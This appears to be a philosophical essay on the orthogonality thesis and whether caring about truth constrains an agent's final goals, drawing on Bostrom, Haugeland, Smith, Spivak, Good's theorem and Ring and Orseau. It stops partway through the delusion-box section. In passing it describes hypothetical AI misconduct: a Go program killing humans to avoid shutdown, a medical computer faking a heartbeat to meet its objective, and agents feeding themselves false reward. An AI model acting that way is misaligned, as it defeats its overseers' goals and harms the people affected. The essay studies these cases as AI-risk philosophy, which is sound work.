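# Whether caring about getting things right limits what an intelligent agent can ultimately want

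## The dispute and its terms

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about a machine, far more intelligent than any human, whose only ultimate aim is that there be as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to work that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. It has become the standard example of a highly capable mind with a pointless goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described alongside it a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another whose only aim is to calculate more decimal places of pi.

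Some philosophers doubt that the idea of an intelligent machine that wants only paperclips is coherent. They argue that a mind has to care about getting things right to count as intelligent, and that a mind that really cared about this could not have just any goal, because it would eventually ask whether paperclips were worth wanting. The usual reply is that the machine can care about truth as much as anyone, because false beliefs would leave it with fewer paperclips, and still want nothing but paperclips. The two sides often mean different things by "intelligence" and "caring", so much of the dispute is about definitions.

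### Goals and utilities

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. In *Orthogonality*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the difference with two neighbours who learn carpentry, one because he needs a table and the other because she enjoys the work. If somebody gave the first neighbour a table, he would no longer have a reason to learn. The paperclip maximizer wants steel, money and electricity only as means to making paperclips, which it wants for their own sake.

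Decision theorists represent what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An expected-utility maximizer picks the act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer's utility is the number of paperclips, and it has to choose between two machines. The old one will make 100 paperclips for certain. The new one is equally likely to make 300 or to jam and make none. The old machine's expected utility is 100 and the new one's is 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150, so the agent chooses the new machine. A second agent has the same beliefs, but its utility is 1 if at least 50 paperclips are made and 0 otherwise. For this agent, the old machine's expected utility is 1 and the new one's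 is 0.5, so it chooses the old machine. The two agents agree on every fact but choose differently, and neither is mistaken about the machines.

The formalism thus separates what an agent knows from what it wants, and lets either vary while the other stays fixed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that decision theory assumes this separation from the start. The paper argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs, so evolved intelligence is already full of values. The objection is fair as a point about the formalism. The mathematics shows that the two agents above can be described without contradiction, but it cannot show that knowledge and wants are separable in every working mind.

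### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that an agent's final goal could in principle be "more or less" anything, however intelligent or unintelligent the agent is. The name refers to his picture of intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at each point on the graph.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. He illustrates the difference with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational; Bostrom takes no stand on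 that, but notes that the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, he argues that even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and be moved by, a machine might plan very well and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

The words "more or less" cover a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory for complicated goals. To have a goal at all, an agent may need to build it into the way it makes decisions, which takes some processing power. And among minds that can modify themselves, one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, take the qualification to rule out only paradoxical goals of this last sort, with no ethical limit implied. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article by Yudkowsky and others, sets aside some further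 cases:

- self-contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd;
- goals that nobody could work out how to pursue, such as bringing about a particular scrambled code computed from the quantum state of the whole universe;
- goals that dictate the agent's own reasoning, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

The same article separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that at least one possible agent pursues paperclips effectively. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature, and that it faces no difficulties beyond those of making paperclips. The main argument for the strong form is a thought experiment in which aliens offer to pay a fortune for each paperclip. A person who accepted would have no special trouble working out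 how to make a great many, and would still remember to eat. Another mind could do the same reasoning and act directly on the results, without needing the money as a motive.

This is a good argument about planning, but it is weaker on whether the second mind would stay as it is once it came to understand itself, because the person in the story has ordinary human reasons for wanting the money and never has to ask whether paperclips matter. The Arbital article acknowledges that it would be evidence against orthogonality if the question "How can I make sure that I go on pursuing this?" turned out to be especially hard to answer for every goal except being nice to all sapient life. A critic can therefore challenge the strong form of orthogonality without proving paperclip maximizers impossible.

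### Thin and thick intelligence

Bostrom uses a thin conception of intelligence, as skill at finding the means to whatever ends an agent has. A thick conception adds a commitment to getting things right, which may extend to judging the ends as well. The philosopher John Haugeland, interviewed by Costas Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), described this commitment as "giving a damn" whether one's theory agrees with what one observes. He thought a deeper responsibility was to be ready to give up the whole theory if it keeps failing. Brian Cantwell Smith similarly distinguished reckoning, which computers do well, from judgment, which he described as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" (quoted in the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*). In *Why AI is Harder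 Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell doubts that a "pure intelligence", free of emotion and bodily need, exists to which one could attach an arbitrary goal.

Müller and Cannon draw a related contrast between instrumental and general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. A chess program cannot reconsider the point of the game in this way. They then imagine a vastly improved Go program that works out that it cannot win if somebody switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why a program that can reason so far beyond the board should never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the standard case for AI risk survives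 their criticism.

The Go argument shows at most that a clever enough machine could have the thought, not that the thought would move it. Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence will probably be able to reconsider its goal but may have no motive to change it, since a change would mean fewer paperclips, and paperclips are what it currently wants. An argument that starts from caring is meant to supply that motive. An agent that cares about getting things right, in the sense at issue, is answerable to how things are, in that error matters to it and moves it to correct itself. If that concern extended to its goals, the agent would have a motive to correct mistaken ones.

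### The argument in three premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Real intelligence requires caring about getting things right.
2. Caring about getting things right includes a commitment to truth, to coherence and to self-correction.
3. Those commitments exclude some final goals, or destabilize them.

These commitments exclude a goal if no agent who has them could hold it. They have the weaker effect of destabilizing a goal if such an agent could start out with it but would tend to lose or change it. Anyone who grants all three premises has to accept that there are some final goals that really intelligent agents either cannot hold or do not keep.

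Arbital's reply to thick definitions challenges the first premise. If a machine can build Dyson spheres (vast structures that would capture most of a star's light), it makes no practical difference whether philosophers call it intelligent, and defining intelligence to exclude paperclip maximizers doesn't make them any less powerful. This reply is decisive against a thick conception that is only a proposal about how to use a word. The first premise has force against Bostrom only as a claim about ability, namely that a system that did not care about getting things right would at some point predict and plan worse than one that did. Dung similarly argues that, to undermine orthogonality, a critic has to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities.

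The standard reply is that the paperclip maximizer cares about truth because truth helps it make paperclips. Which premise this challenges depends on the sort of caring the first premise requires. If caring about truth as a means is enough, the paperclip maximizer meets the requirement, and the reply challenges the third premise, since a commitment that exists to serve making paperclips is unlikely to count against making them. If the agent must care about truth for its own sake, the reply challenges the first premise, since an agent that knows which investigations will be useful later can do science without valuing knowledge for its own sake. A defender has to choose one sense of "caring" and use it throughout, because the argument fails if the word means caring about truth as a means in the first premise and caring about it for its own sake in the third.

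Other critics object to the second premise. They accept that an intelligent agent corrects itself but dispute how far the correction goes. Agents revise their beliefs when the evidence changes and their plans when the plans fail. This does not show that they also revise their final goals, and Bostrom holds that they have an instrumental reason to keep those goals unchanged, which he calls goal-content integrity. Such critics can accept everything Haugeland says about scientists and their theories and still deny that it applies to a scientist's final goals.

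Even if self-correction does reach final goals, the third premise faces another objection. Truth is a standard for beliefs, and coherence is a standard for how beliefs and preferences fit together, but a preference for more paperclips over fewer is coherent. An agent could examine that preference, find no false belief behind it and no conflict within it, and keep it. A defender of the premise must therefore show how the goal itself could be mistaken. There may be truths about what is worth wanting, or the idea of a paperclip may stop making clear sense once the agent's picture of the world has changed enough.

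### How much the argument would prove

Suppose the premises survive. The conclusion still speaks only of "some" final goals, and that word can cover very different results.

The weakest version of the argument rules out only a few degenerate goals, either as impossible, like self-contradictory goals, or as unstable, like the wish to be stupid. Bostrom and Arbital concede nearly all of this when they state the orthogonality thesis. A much stronger version rules out arbitrary goals in general, including maximizing paperclips, and so contradicts the thesis. It is also much easier to refute, since a single coherent description of an agent that cares about getting things right and wants only paperclips would be enough. An intermediate version holds that arbitrary goals are possible but unstable or unlikely. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, defends a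 version of this view. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer exists somewhere among possible minds but denies that we should expect such a goal to survive realistic training, competition and self-modification.

Which of these matter for AI risk depends on the role orthogonality plays in the argument. Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. If the second premise is true, it does not follow that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be harmless. As Arbital puts it, if the builders of an AI get its goals wrong, the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord.

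Ruling out a handful of degenerate goals does not restore the comforting thought, because many dangerous goals remain and the argument for risk requires only that a powerful machine could end up with one of them. But if the goal of making paperclips and all goals like it were ruled out, the second premise would be false as it stands.

The intermediate conclusion is compatible with the premise but can still weaken the argument for risk that relies on it, because the thesis concerns what is possible and risk depends on what is likely. Dung notes this when discussing the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that machines may learn moral sensitivity along with their other abilities. If so, an immoral superintelligence would be possible but improbable, which is consistent with Bostrom's wording but would undermine the case for existential risk. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns logical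 possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal. He adds that a machine devoted to calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values. This is a separate claim about engineering, and someone who accepts the intermediate conclusion can dispute it.

Neither of the stronger conclusions guarantees safety, though. An unstable goal may last long enough to do damage, and *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* identifies its hardest objection as the case of a machine that wins control of everything while its goal is still a stupid one. Safety also depends on which goals remain once the arbitrary ones have gone. The same essay expects minds to drift towards pursuing intelligence for its own sake, and does not claim that they will care about human beings. Arbital reports that the AI researcher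 Paul Christiano gives some weight to a related possibility, that only certain goals can stay stable in powerful systems and that human-friendly ones are not among them.

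## What caring about getting things right involves

The argument's first premise, that real intelligence requires caring about getting things right, comes mainly from Haugeland. He arrived at it by asking how a thought, a sentence or a map can be about anything, a question with no obvious connection to goals.

### Thought and the possibility of error

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". Some things have it only because of the intentionality of something else. A shopping list, for example, is about milk because the person who wrote it was thinking of milk. Haugeland called this kind of intentionality "derivative" and the kind that doesn't depend on another source "original". Derivative intentionality ultimately has to come from original intentionality, so anyone who wants to explain how thought is possible has to explain the original kind.

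In his interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland sketches an explanation. A thought can be right about a thing only if it could have been wrong about it, because we learn nothing about whatever passes a test that nothing can fail. The thing itself also has to be what makes the thought wrong. If a belief about tomorrow's weather counted as wrong only when the neighbours objected to it, the belief would be answerable to the neighbours, and it is hard to see how it would be about the weather.

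Haugeland used science to show what caring about getting things right takes in practice. Trained scientists, using instruments and procedures, can get results nobody chose. Their theories rule out some imaginable results, so the results they get can contradict the theories. Haugeland thought that scientific claims deserve belief because they have survived this risk. Astrological claims face no comparable risk, so their survival gives little reason to believe them.

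A conflict between theory and evidence has no effect on someone who doesn't mind it. A researcher might find that her measurements contradict her theory, record both, and go on using the theory as before. Although she has a laboratory and equations, no experimental result could ever correct her. Haugeland held that such a person could not be a scientist, and that science therefore depends on people committed to resolving the conflicts they find.

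He offered science as a special case, and extending the argument from science to all thinking is less secure. A child who looks for her ball under the sofa can be wrong about where it is. Being wrong matters to her, but perhaps only because she wants the ball. The argument so far does not show that she must value accuracy for its own sake.

Most conflicts between theory and observation in science require what Haugeland called ordinary responsibility, the effort to bring the two back into line. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. They kept the theory, worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed as well, they predicted another planet, but nobody ever found it, and the anomaly remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory. This case required Haugeland's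 deeper kind of responsibility, existential commitment, which is the readiness to give up a whole theory or practice that persistently fails. He connected it with what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a crisis and what the philosopher Martin Heidegger called anxiety.

Haugeland said that the deeper responsibility must exist "at least sometimes and in some people" for distinctively human thought to exist. A critic of the orthogonality thesis needs a stronger claim, because on his wording an individual could think perfectly well without ever being ready to abandon a theory, as long as other people were.

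One can make a better case for the requirement by asking what a system could do without it. A planner that could patch its theories but never replace one would still be searching for an unseen planet near Mercury to reconcile Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory of gravity. Sooner or later it would predict worse than a rival that could replace its theories. The first premise needs this sort of claim about ability, but we can't infer anything from this claim alone about the aims that the theories serve.

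### Chess pieces and constitutive standards

A thinker can compare an observation only with other observations, not with the thing itself, so it isn't obvious how the thing could show that an observation was wrong. Haugeland's fullest answer is in "Truth and Rule-Following", the main essay in his 1998 collection *Having Thought*. The philosopher Henry Jackman, who criticizes the essay in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, illustrates the problem with a walker who sees an animal across a field and takes it for a deer, but from close up sees a cow. The two sightings conflict only if the walker also holds that deer do not turn into cows. Otherwise, there might have been a deer then and a cow now. Given that belief, several close sightings of a cow outweigh one distant sighting of a deer, and the walker can conclude that the first sighting was a mistake.

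Haugeland called principles of this sort constitutive standards. They determine what it is to be a thing of a certain kind, and so which combinations of observations are impossible. His favourite example was chess. Temple (2017) explains in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge* that the constitutive standards of chess determine what a rook is, while the rules cover what players may do with it. The standards often include things that no rulebook mentions. Poker, for instance, requires cards that are opaque and don't turn themselves over.

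Playing chess takes two sorts of skill. Mundane skills are the abilities to recognize the pieces, move them and respond to the other player. Constitutive skills are the abilities to tell whether what happens on the board meets the game's standards. If somebody slides a rook diagonally, a player with only mundane skills might take the piece for an oddly shaped bishop, or notice a rook moving strangely, and think no more about it. A player who also has constitutive skills sees that it is a rook and that the move is illegal.

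The player also has to refuse to let the move stand. Haugeland distinguished this refusal from a social obligation, which one owes to other people and which they can enforce. He described it as "more like a dedicated or even a devoted way of living", a resolve that the player has to supply. This resolve has to be fairly stubborn. If at the first awkward sighting the walker gave up the principle that deer don't turn into cows, no sighting could ever count against another. But it can't be unconditional, because sometimes the standards themselves cause the trouble. On this account, a person who cares about getting things right keeps to a framework firmly enough for errors to show up, and drops it if the errors persist.

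The stubbornness also explains why Haugeland would not let agreement settle what is true. If everyone starts greeting each other in a new way, they can't all be wrong about how people greet each other. But a whole community can follow its accepted procedures perfectly and still be mistaken about the planet Mercury. Temple explains that Haugeland had largely agreed with the philosopher Robert Brandom but broke with him on this point, coming to think that correctness needs a source besides social norms.

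Temple uses the account to distinguish human thought from that of other clever animals. One community of chimpanzees in the Congo basin fishes for termites with two tools, a stout stick and a brush made from particular materials. Temple credits the chimpanzees with reasoning about means and ends and with customs about what each tool is for. He denies that they have constitutive commitment, because they show no sign of noticing that two of their skills conflict and revising one to resolve it. If he is right, thin intelligence, at least in modest amounts, does not depend on the kind of caring Haugeland described. A defender of the first premise would have to show that the two occur together at some higher level of intelligence, as the example of Mercury suggests they might.

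### Jackman's objection

Jackman accepts that error requires general standards as well as particular observations. He objects that Haugeland lets observations be wrong but never quite the standards. Haugeland does allow people to revise their standards, but he holds that anyone who does so changes the game. It follows that a set of standards can turn out to be unworkable but not false.

This is reasonable for chess. If two people agree that rooks may move diagonally, they have invented another game rather than corrected an error about rooks. Jackman thinks it is much less reasonable for the rest of the world. He borrows an example from Hilary Putnam, in which we discover that all the things we have been calling cats were always robots. If being an animal is one of the constitutive standards for cats, Haugeland would have to conclude that there had never been any cats. The natural conclusion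 is that there were cats all along and we were wrong about what they are.

The same difficulty affects Haugeland's treatment of scientific revolutions. He holds that physicists before and after a revolution deal with different objects because they have different standards. But if the older standards proved unworkable, the older physicists were not studying objects of their own either, and most of what they said was about nothing. Jackman proposes instead that people who revise their standards are trying to discover the rules of a game they were already playing, which would mean that both sorts of skill could be mistaken.

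His amendment seems right for empirical subjects, and it helps the case against orthogonality. If an agent can only discover that its framework is unworkable, it has no reason to change one that works. But if frameworks can also be false, an agent that cares about getting things right might have to give up one that was serving it well.

### Reckoning and judgment

Smith adopted much of this. His book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is dedicated to Haugeland, who was also his main philosophical interlocutor in it, according to a review by Krishnan (2020). Smith used "reckoning" to mean the manipulation of representations by systems that don't understand what the representations are about and can't hold them to account. Keer (2022), in *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes his definition of judgment, which, unlike reckoning, requires a thinker to know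 the difference between appearance and reality and to "defer" to the world. To defer is to accept that a representation has to be revised or abandoned when it doesn't match the world.

In one of his examples, somebody tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. A trickster swaps the stick just before the computer starts, so the file goes to the wrong one. A person might be fooled too, but a person who meant *this* stick would regard the copy as a mistake on learning about the swap. The computer can represent the stick only as whatever is in the slot. Checking the serial number would only make the description longer, and a better trickster could forge the number.

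In Haugeland's account, a chess player is committed to a domain whose standards determine what its objects are. Smith added a commitment to the world itself, which he thought was always richer than any set of categories people apply to it. The number of islands in a bay, for instance, depends on how large a rock has to be before we call it an island, but the rocks have the same detail whichever size we choose. This comes close to what Jackman asks for, because an agent whose loyalty is to the world and not to its own categories can find that the categories were wrong. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes a further condition, that the difference between being right and being wrong must matter to the system itself and not only to its users.

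Smith also used "judgment" in a broader sense, comparing it in a passage that Keer quotes to *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, and associating a lack of it with a failure to uphold justice and humanity. Keer finds it hard to tell how this fits with the detailed material about objects and representations. The answer matters here because a concern for justice would rule out maximizing paperclips regardless of the harm, though only because Smith put justice into the definition. If judgment just means deferring to the world, an agent could defer to the world about steel, electricity and the number of paperclips, and still maximize paperclips.

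Smith thought a machine could lack judgment and still be powerful. In the summary of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, he predicted that AI would produce "world-changing reckoning systems", and he feared that people would rely on them where judgment was needed. He also described judgment as the standard to which human thinking should aspire, which implies that people often fall short of it. A paperclip maximizer could therefore be a very powerful reckoning system, even if Smith would not have called it genuinely intelligent.

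### Spivak on care

Neither Haugeland nor Smith says much about how caring works. In a comment on Keer's review, the writer David Chapman, who had not read the book, guessed that its key observation was that nobody clearly understands what really caring about the world could mean. The mathematician David Spivak agrees that there is no theory of care but attempts a provisional account in *Who cares about a computation?* (2026). He begins with the people, often women, who worked as "computers" before the machines existed. Alan Turing described the mechanical part of their work (reading symbols, replacing them, moving along the page and keeping track of their place) but left out why they did it, because he didn't need it for his description.

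Spivak describes caring about something as seeing a possibility for it and trying to stay faithful to that possibility "beyond any particular model, measurement, or goal". A father who wants a happy life for his daughter might believe she is shy, judge how she is doing by her school reports, and try to get her into a music school. But he could be wrong about the shyness, the reports could stay good while she becomes miserable, and the music school could turn out to be a bad idea. If he cares about her, he lets what he learns about her change his mind on each point.

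Spivak's main example is a computer in charge of a patient and told that success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer could install a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. It would then have met its objective, and the patient's death would give it no reason to look again. Its designers could add a condition, such as a minimum blood pressure, but the machine might find a way to satisfy that too without keeping the patient alive. A nurse who cared for the patient would also lack a perfect definition of success, but when she heard what the machine had done, she would run to check on the patient. Spivak thinks the paperclip maximizer is frightening for the same reason as the computer, because meeting its objective still counts as success unless somebody has added a condition that rules it out.

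The example clearly shows the difference between caring about a thing and caring about a measure of it. It is less clear whether the computer makes a mistake. If it wants only the sound of a heartbeat, it got exactly what it wanted, and all its beliefs may be true. In that case, the people who gave it the instruction made the error. If it wants the patient to live and listens for a heartbeat only as a sign of life, it already has a reason to distrust a recording. The nurse's conduct can therefore be described simply in terms of final and instrumental goals. She wants the patient to live for the patient's own sake, and she drops a measure that no longer tracks whether the patient is alive.

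Spivak would probably say that this description leaves out the hardest part. He imagines a future AI that cares for the servers it runs on. He argues that the servers' decline would have to bother the AI, beyond the AI merely tracking their condition, and that repairing them should be the easiest way for it to stop being bothered. An AI that could switch off the signal instead would have the same fault as the machine that played the recording. He says he doesn't know how to specify such a system, but he expects somebody will build one.

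Spivak also argues that care improves performance. He reports that language models in 2026 do a poor job unless he keeps checking on them, and that the exchange soon becomes useless when he stops caring about the work, though this is one user's experience. He also grants that computers can now pursue a goal through setbacks if somebody sets them to it, so persistence, at least, does not require care. He thinks they lack whatever makes a person return to unfinished business without being prompted.

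### What these accounts require of an agent's ends

All three accounts require an agent to mind being wrong, and not only to want agreement with itself. This concern must be strong enough to change what the agent believes and does. The question for the orthogonality thesis is whether an agent that met this requirement could still have paperclips as its only final goal.

Haugeland's own example, chess, suggests that an agent can care about getting things right while pursuing a highly arbitrary goal. His committed player insists on legal moves and notices when something has gone wrong, but his account never requires her to ask whether chess is worth playing. A paperclip maximizer could be committed to its work in the same way. It would have standards for what counts as a paperclip and the skill to recognize a fake, and it would refuse to count a bent nail or a picture of a paperclip. It would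 also give up a theory of metallurgy that kept failing.

Haugeland goes further in two places in the interview. He speaks of taking responsibility for what one values as well as for what one does, and he calls this capacity the deepest essence of humanity. He also says that the world eventually gives its verdict on designs, institutions and even "our sense of what is worth striving for", but he doesn't say what that verdict would consist of. His clearest case is a practical skill, where the verdict is success or failure. A cyclist who falls off has failed because she was trying to stay on. If the verdict on making paperclips takes the same form, an agent that makes many of them has succeeded. Judging the aim itself would require a standard other than success in achieving it, which the cyclist example doesn't provide.

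On Haugeland's original account, a framework can fail only by proving unworkable. If goals are like frameworks, then a goal is at risk only when nobody can pursue it successfully, and making paperclips is clearly workable. Jackman objects that a framework can also be false, because it is meant to describe something independent of it. For goals to be false in a similar way, they too would have to be meant to match something independent of them.

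Spivak comes nearer to the question, because he says outright that a person who cares treats goals as open to revision. But the goals in his examples are ways of serving something else. The father gives up on the music school for his daughter's sake, and the nurse stops trusting the sound for the patient's sake. Neither revises that concern for the other person, which is their reason for revising everything else. An agent could care about paperclips in the same way. It would not be content with a counter stuck at a billion, and it would change the design if its paperclips kept snapping. Spivak might answer that nobody can see a possibility for a paperclip as one can for a child. But he allows that an AI might care about servers, so he would need to explain why paperclips are different.

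Spivak's account excludes an agent that wants only a high number on the counter, whatever that number measures, because such an agent doesn't care about anything in his sense. Interpreted strictly, the account also excludes any maximizer with a fixed utility function, even one that pays close attention to real paperclips. Spivak says that no particular objective exhausts what a caring agent is answerable to, and such a maximizer is answerable only to its utility function. But the strict interpretation makes the first premise harder to defend, because one would have to show that an agent with a fixed utility function must be worse at predicting and planning, and Spivak's remarks about language models don't show this.

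Spivak also says explicitly that care is not goodness. His example is Hitler, who cared about a Germany without Jews. Spivak argues that this care was bound to be frustrated because it rested on a falsehood. Jews were not holding Germany back, so nothing Hitler did to them could have fixed what he wanted to fix. This argument treats persecution as a means to a thriving Germany and faults the belief that one would lead to the other. It doesn't apply to someone who wants the persecution for its own sake. The falsehood also didn't lead Hitler to change his mind, so the case doesn't even show that care makes such projects unstable. For Spivak, the question of which cares can coexist and build something lasting belongs to ethics, and an agent may care a great deal about its project without ever asking that question.

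These accounts imply a limit on final goals only with the further premise that an agent that cares about getting things right treats its final goals as possibly mistaken by some standard other than the goals themselves, and gives up any goal that fails that standard. The existence of such a standard would not be enough. If the agent's concern with error did not extend to goals that fail it, the agent could recognize that wanting paperclips was a mistake and still keep making them.

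## Caring about truth as a means to any goal

A paperclip maximizer has to choose between mines, suppliers and machines, and false beliefs about them will lead it to choose badly. An agent that only wants to count grains of sand also has to make choices, so it has the same kind of reason to find out the truth. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good formalized this idea in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. He proved that an ideal expected-utility maximizer never lowers its expected utility by collecting free evidence before it acts.

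### Good's theorem

Suppose a paperclip maximizer has a load of ore that is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2. Process A makes 100 paperclips from type 1 ore but only 20 from type 2, while process B makes 60 from either. The maximizer may be able to test the ore before it chooses a process.

| | Type 1 ore | Type 2 ore | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Process B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
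| Accurate test, then the better process | 100 | 60 | 80 |

Without the test, the maximizer can expect at most 60 paperclips. With a free and accurate test it can expect 80, so it should be willing to give up as many as 20 paperclips for it.

A less reliable test is still worth something. If the test is right 75% of the time, a "type 1" result raises process A's expected output to 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80, and a "type 2" result lowers it to 40, which makes B the better choice. The two results are equally likely, so the maximizer can expect 70 paperclips, and the test is worth 10. One time in eight, the ore will be type 2 but the test will indicate type 1, and the maximizer will make 20 paperclips when it could have made 60. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only what the agent can expect before it sees the result. A test is worth nothing if no result would change the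 agent's choice. That would be the case here if process A made 70 paperclips from type 2 ore, because A would then beat B on both types.

The general proof is short. Let P(h) be the probability of a hypothesis h, and u(a, h) the utility of doing act a if h is true. An agent that acts at once can expect

maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a, h).

An agent that first makes an observation with possible results e can expect

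Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) u(a, h),

where P(h | e) is the probability of h given the result e. Let a* be the act that the agent would choose without looking. The agent could always look and then do a* regardless of the result, and this plan has exactly the same expected utility as not looking, because the probabilities after the various results average out to the probabilities before. But after each result the agent will in fact do whatever is best given that result, which is at least as good as a*. Looking is therefore never worse, and it is better if some possible result would make another act better than a*.

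Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A horse may have one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many more. If each probability is correct relative to its evidence, why should we bet by the better-informed one? Good answered that we can expect to do at least as well by it. He added that consulting evidence we already have is a kind of observation, so the result also supports using everything we know. Torsell shows that others had made similar arguments earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to agents whose evidence leaves them uncertain about what they observed.

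The proof holds whatever the utilities measure, so it applies to a paperclip maximizer. It supports Arbital's point that an agent can do science without valuing knowledge for its own sake. A maximizer with no curiosity would still study electromagnetism if it expected the work to lead to more paperclips.

### Conditions on the theorem

The proof assumes that the agent will maximize expected utility after it looks and will update by conditionalization, so when it learns e, it adopts P(h | e) as its new probability for h. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that looking must also not change the events that the success of the agent's acts depends on.

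They argue that even then the theorem may fail when observation is inexact. In their example, an unmarked clock has one hand with 60 possible positions. If the hand is at 53, an observer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so she becomes about 67% confident that the position is even, although it is odd. If somebody sells bets on "odd" and "even" that cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, she will buy the losing one. This happens wherever the hand is, so she would do better not to look.

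The example works only if the observer doesn't know exactly what evidence she has received. If she knew that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54", she could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow accept that this description of her evidence is disputable, but they think the dispute is enough to show that Good's theorem isn't a platitude. The problem is probably minor for a machine that records its sensors' exact readings, because the machine can reason from the fact that it got a particular reading.

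More often, the problem is that getting information takes resources. If the accurate ore test uses up 25 paperclips, the maximizer can expect to end up with 55 if it runs the test and 60 if it doesn't. Information also isn't free if getting it takes time or computing power that the agent could have used for something else. A maximizer therefore has no reason to learn everything it can, and learning most of the facts in the universe would never gain it even one paperclip.

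Ignorance can also benefit an agent because of how others react to what it knows. Suppose a buyer values type 1 ore at the equivalent of 150 paperclips and type 2 ore at 40, and offers the maximizer 90 for the untested load. The maximizer should sell, since it could expect only 80 from testing and processing the ore. But if the buyer sees it run the test and cannot learn the result, the buyer will withdraw the offer. The buyer knows that the maximizer can make 100 paperclips from type 1 ore, and so would accept 90 only for type 2. No other price would suit them both, so the maximizer can expect only 80 paperclips, 10 fewer than if it had not run the free test. If it could test the ore secretly, it would keep type 1 and sell type 2, and could expect 95.

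The philosopher Gregory Wheeler describes the standard view of such cases, which is that they aren't real exceptions to the rule about free information because learning has a hidden cost. That seems right about the ore, since the test costs the maximizer a sale. The cost is harder to identify in a case from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. An agent has to choose between a black box and a white box, and may first check whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to check, and otherwise $2 in the white box. The agent thinks the two equally likely. If it doesn't check, it will take the white box and can expect $1. If it does, it will become confident that the predictor foresaw this, and take the black box. But the money is already in place, and before checking, the agent thinks there is only a 50% chance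 that it is in the black box, so it can expect only 50 cents from checking. This calculation assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause and not by what it would indicate. Whether or not these cases are real exceptions, an agent that wants only money or paperclips will sometimes prefer not to know something.

### The delusion box

Some agents have a more basic reason to avoid the truth, because what they want depends on what they believe or perceive. Schwarz gives the example of someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography but would prefer the biography if she knew who the novel's villain was. Finding out beforehand would make her choice better informed, but she would enjoy her reading less.

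Ring and Orseau studied an extreme version of the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agents are variations on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. All of an agent's observations of the environment pass through a "delusion box", which the agent can program to replace them with any others. Ring and Orseau asked which of four kinds of agent would do so.

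- The reinforcement-learning agent wants as much reward as possible, and its reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to send it a 1 at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent wants its observations to show that it has reached some goal, and prefers this to happen soon. It uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success, if this is quicker than reaching the goal in the environment.
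- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to produce a sequence so simple that it hardly ever makes a mistake.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants its observations to rule out as many possible environments as they can. A box running the agent's own program can teach it little about the environment outside, so it avoids using the box all the time.

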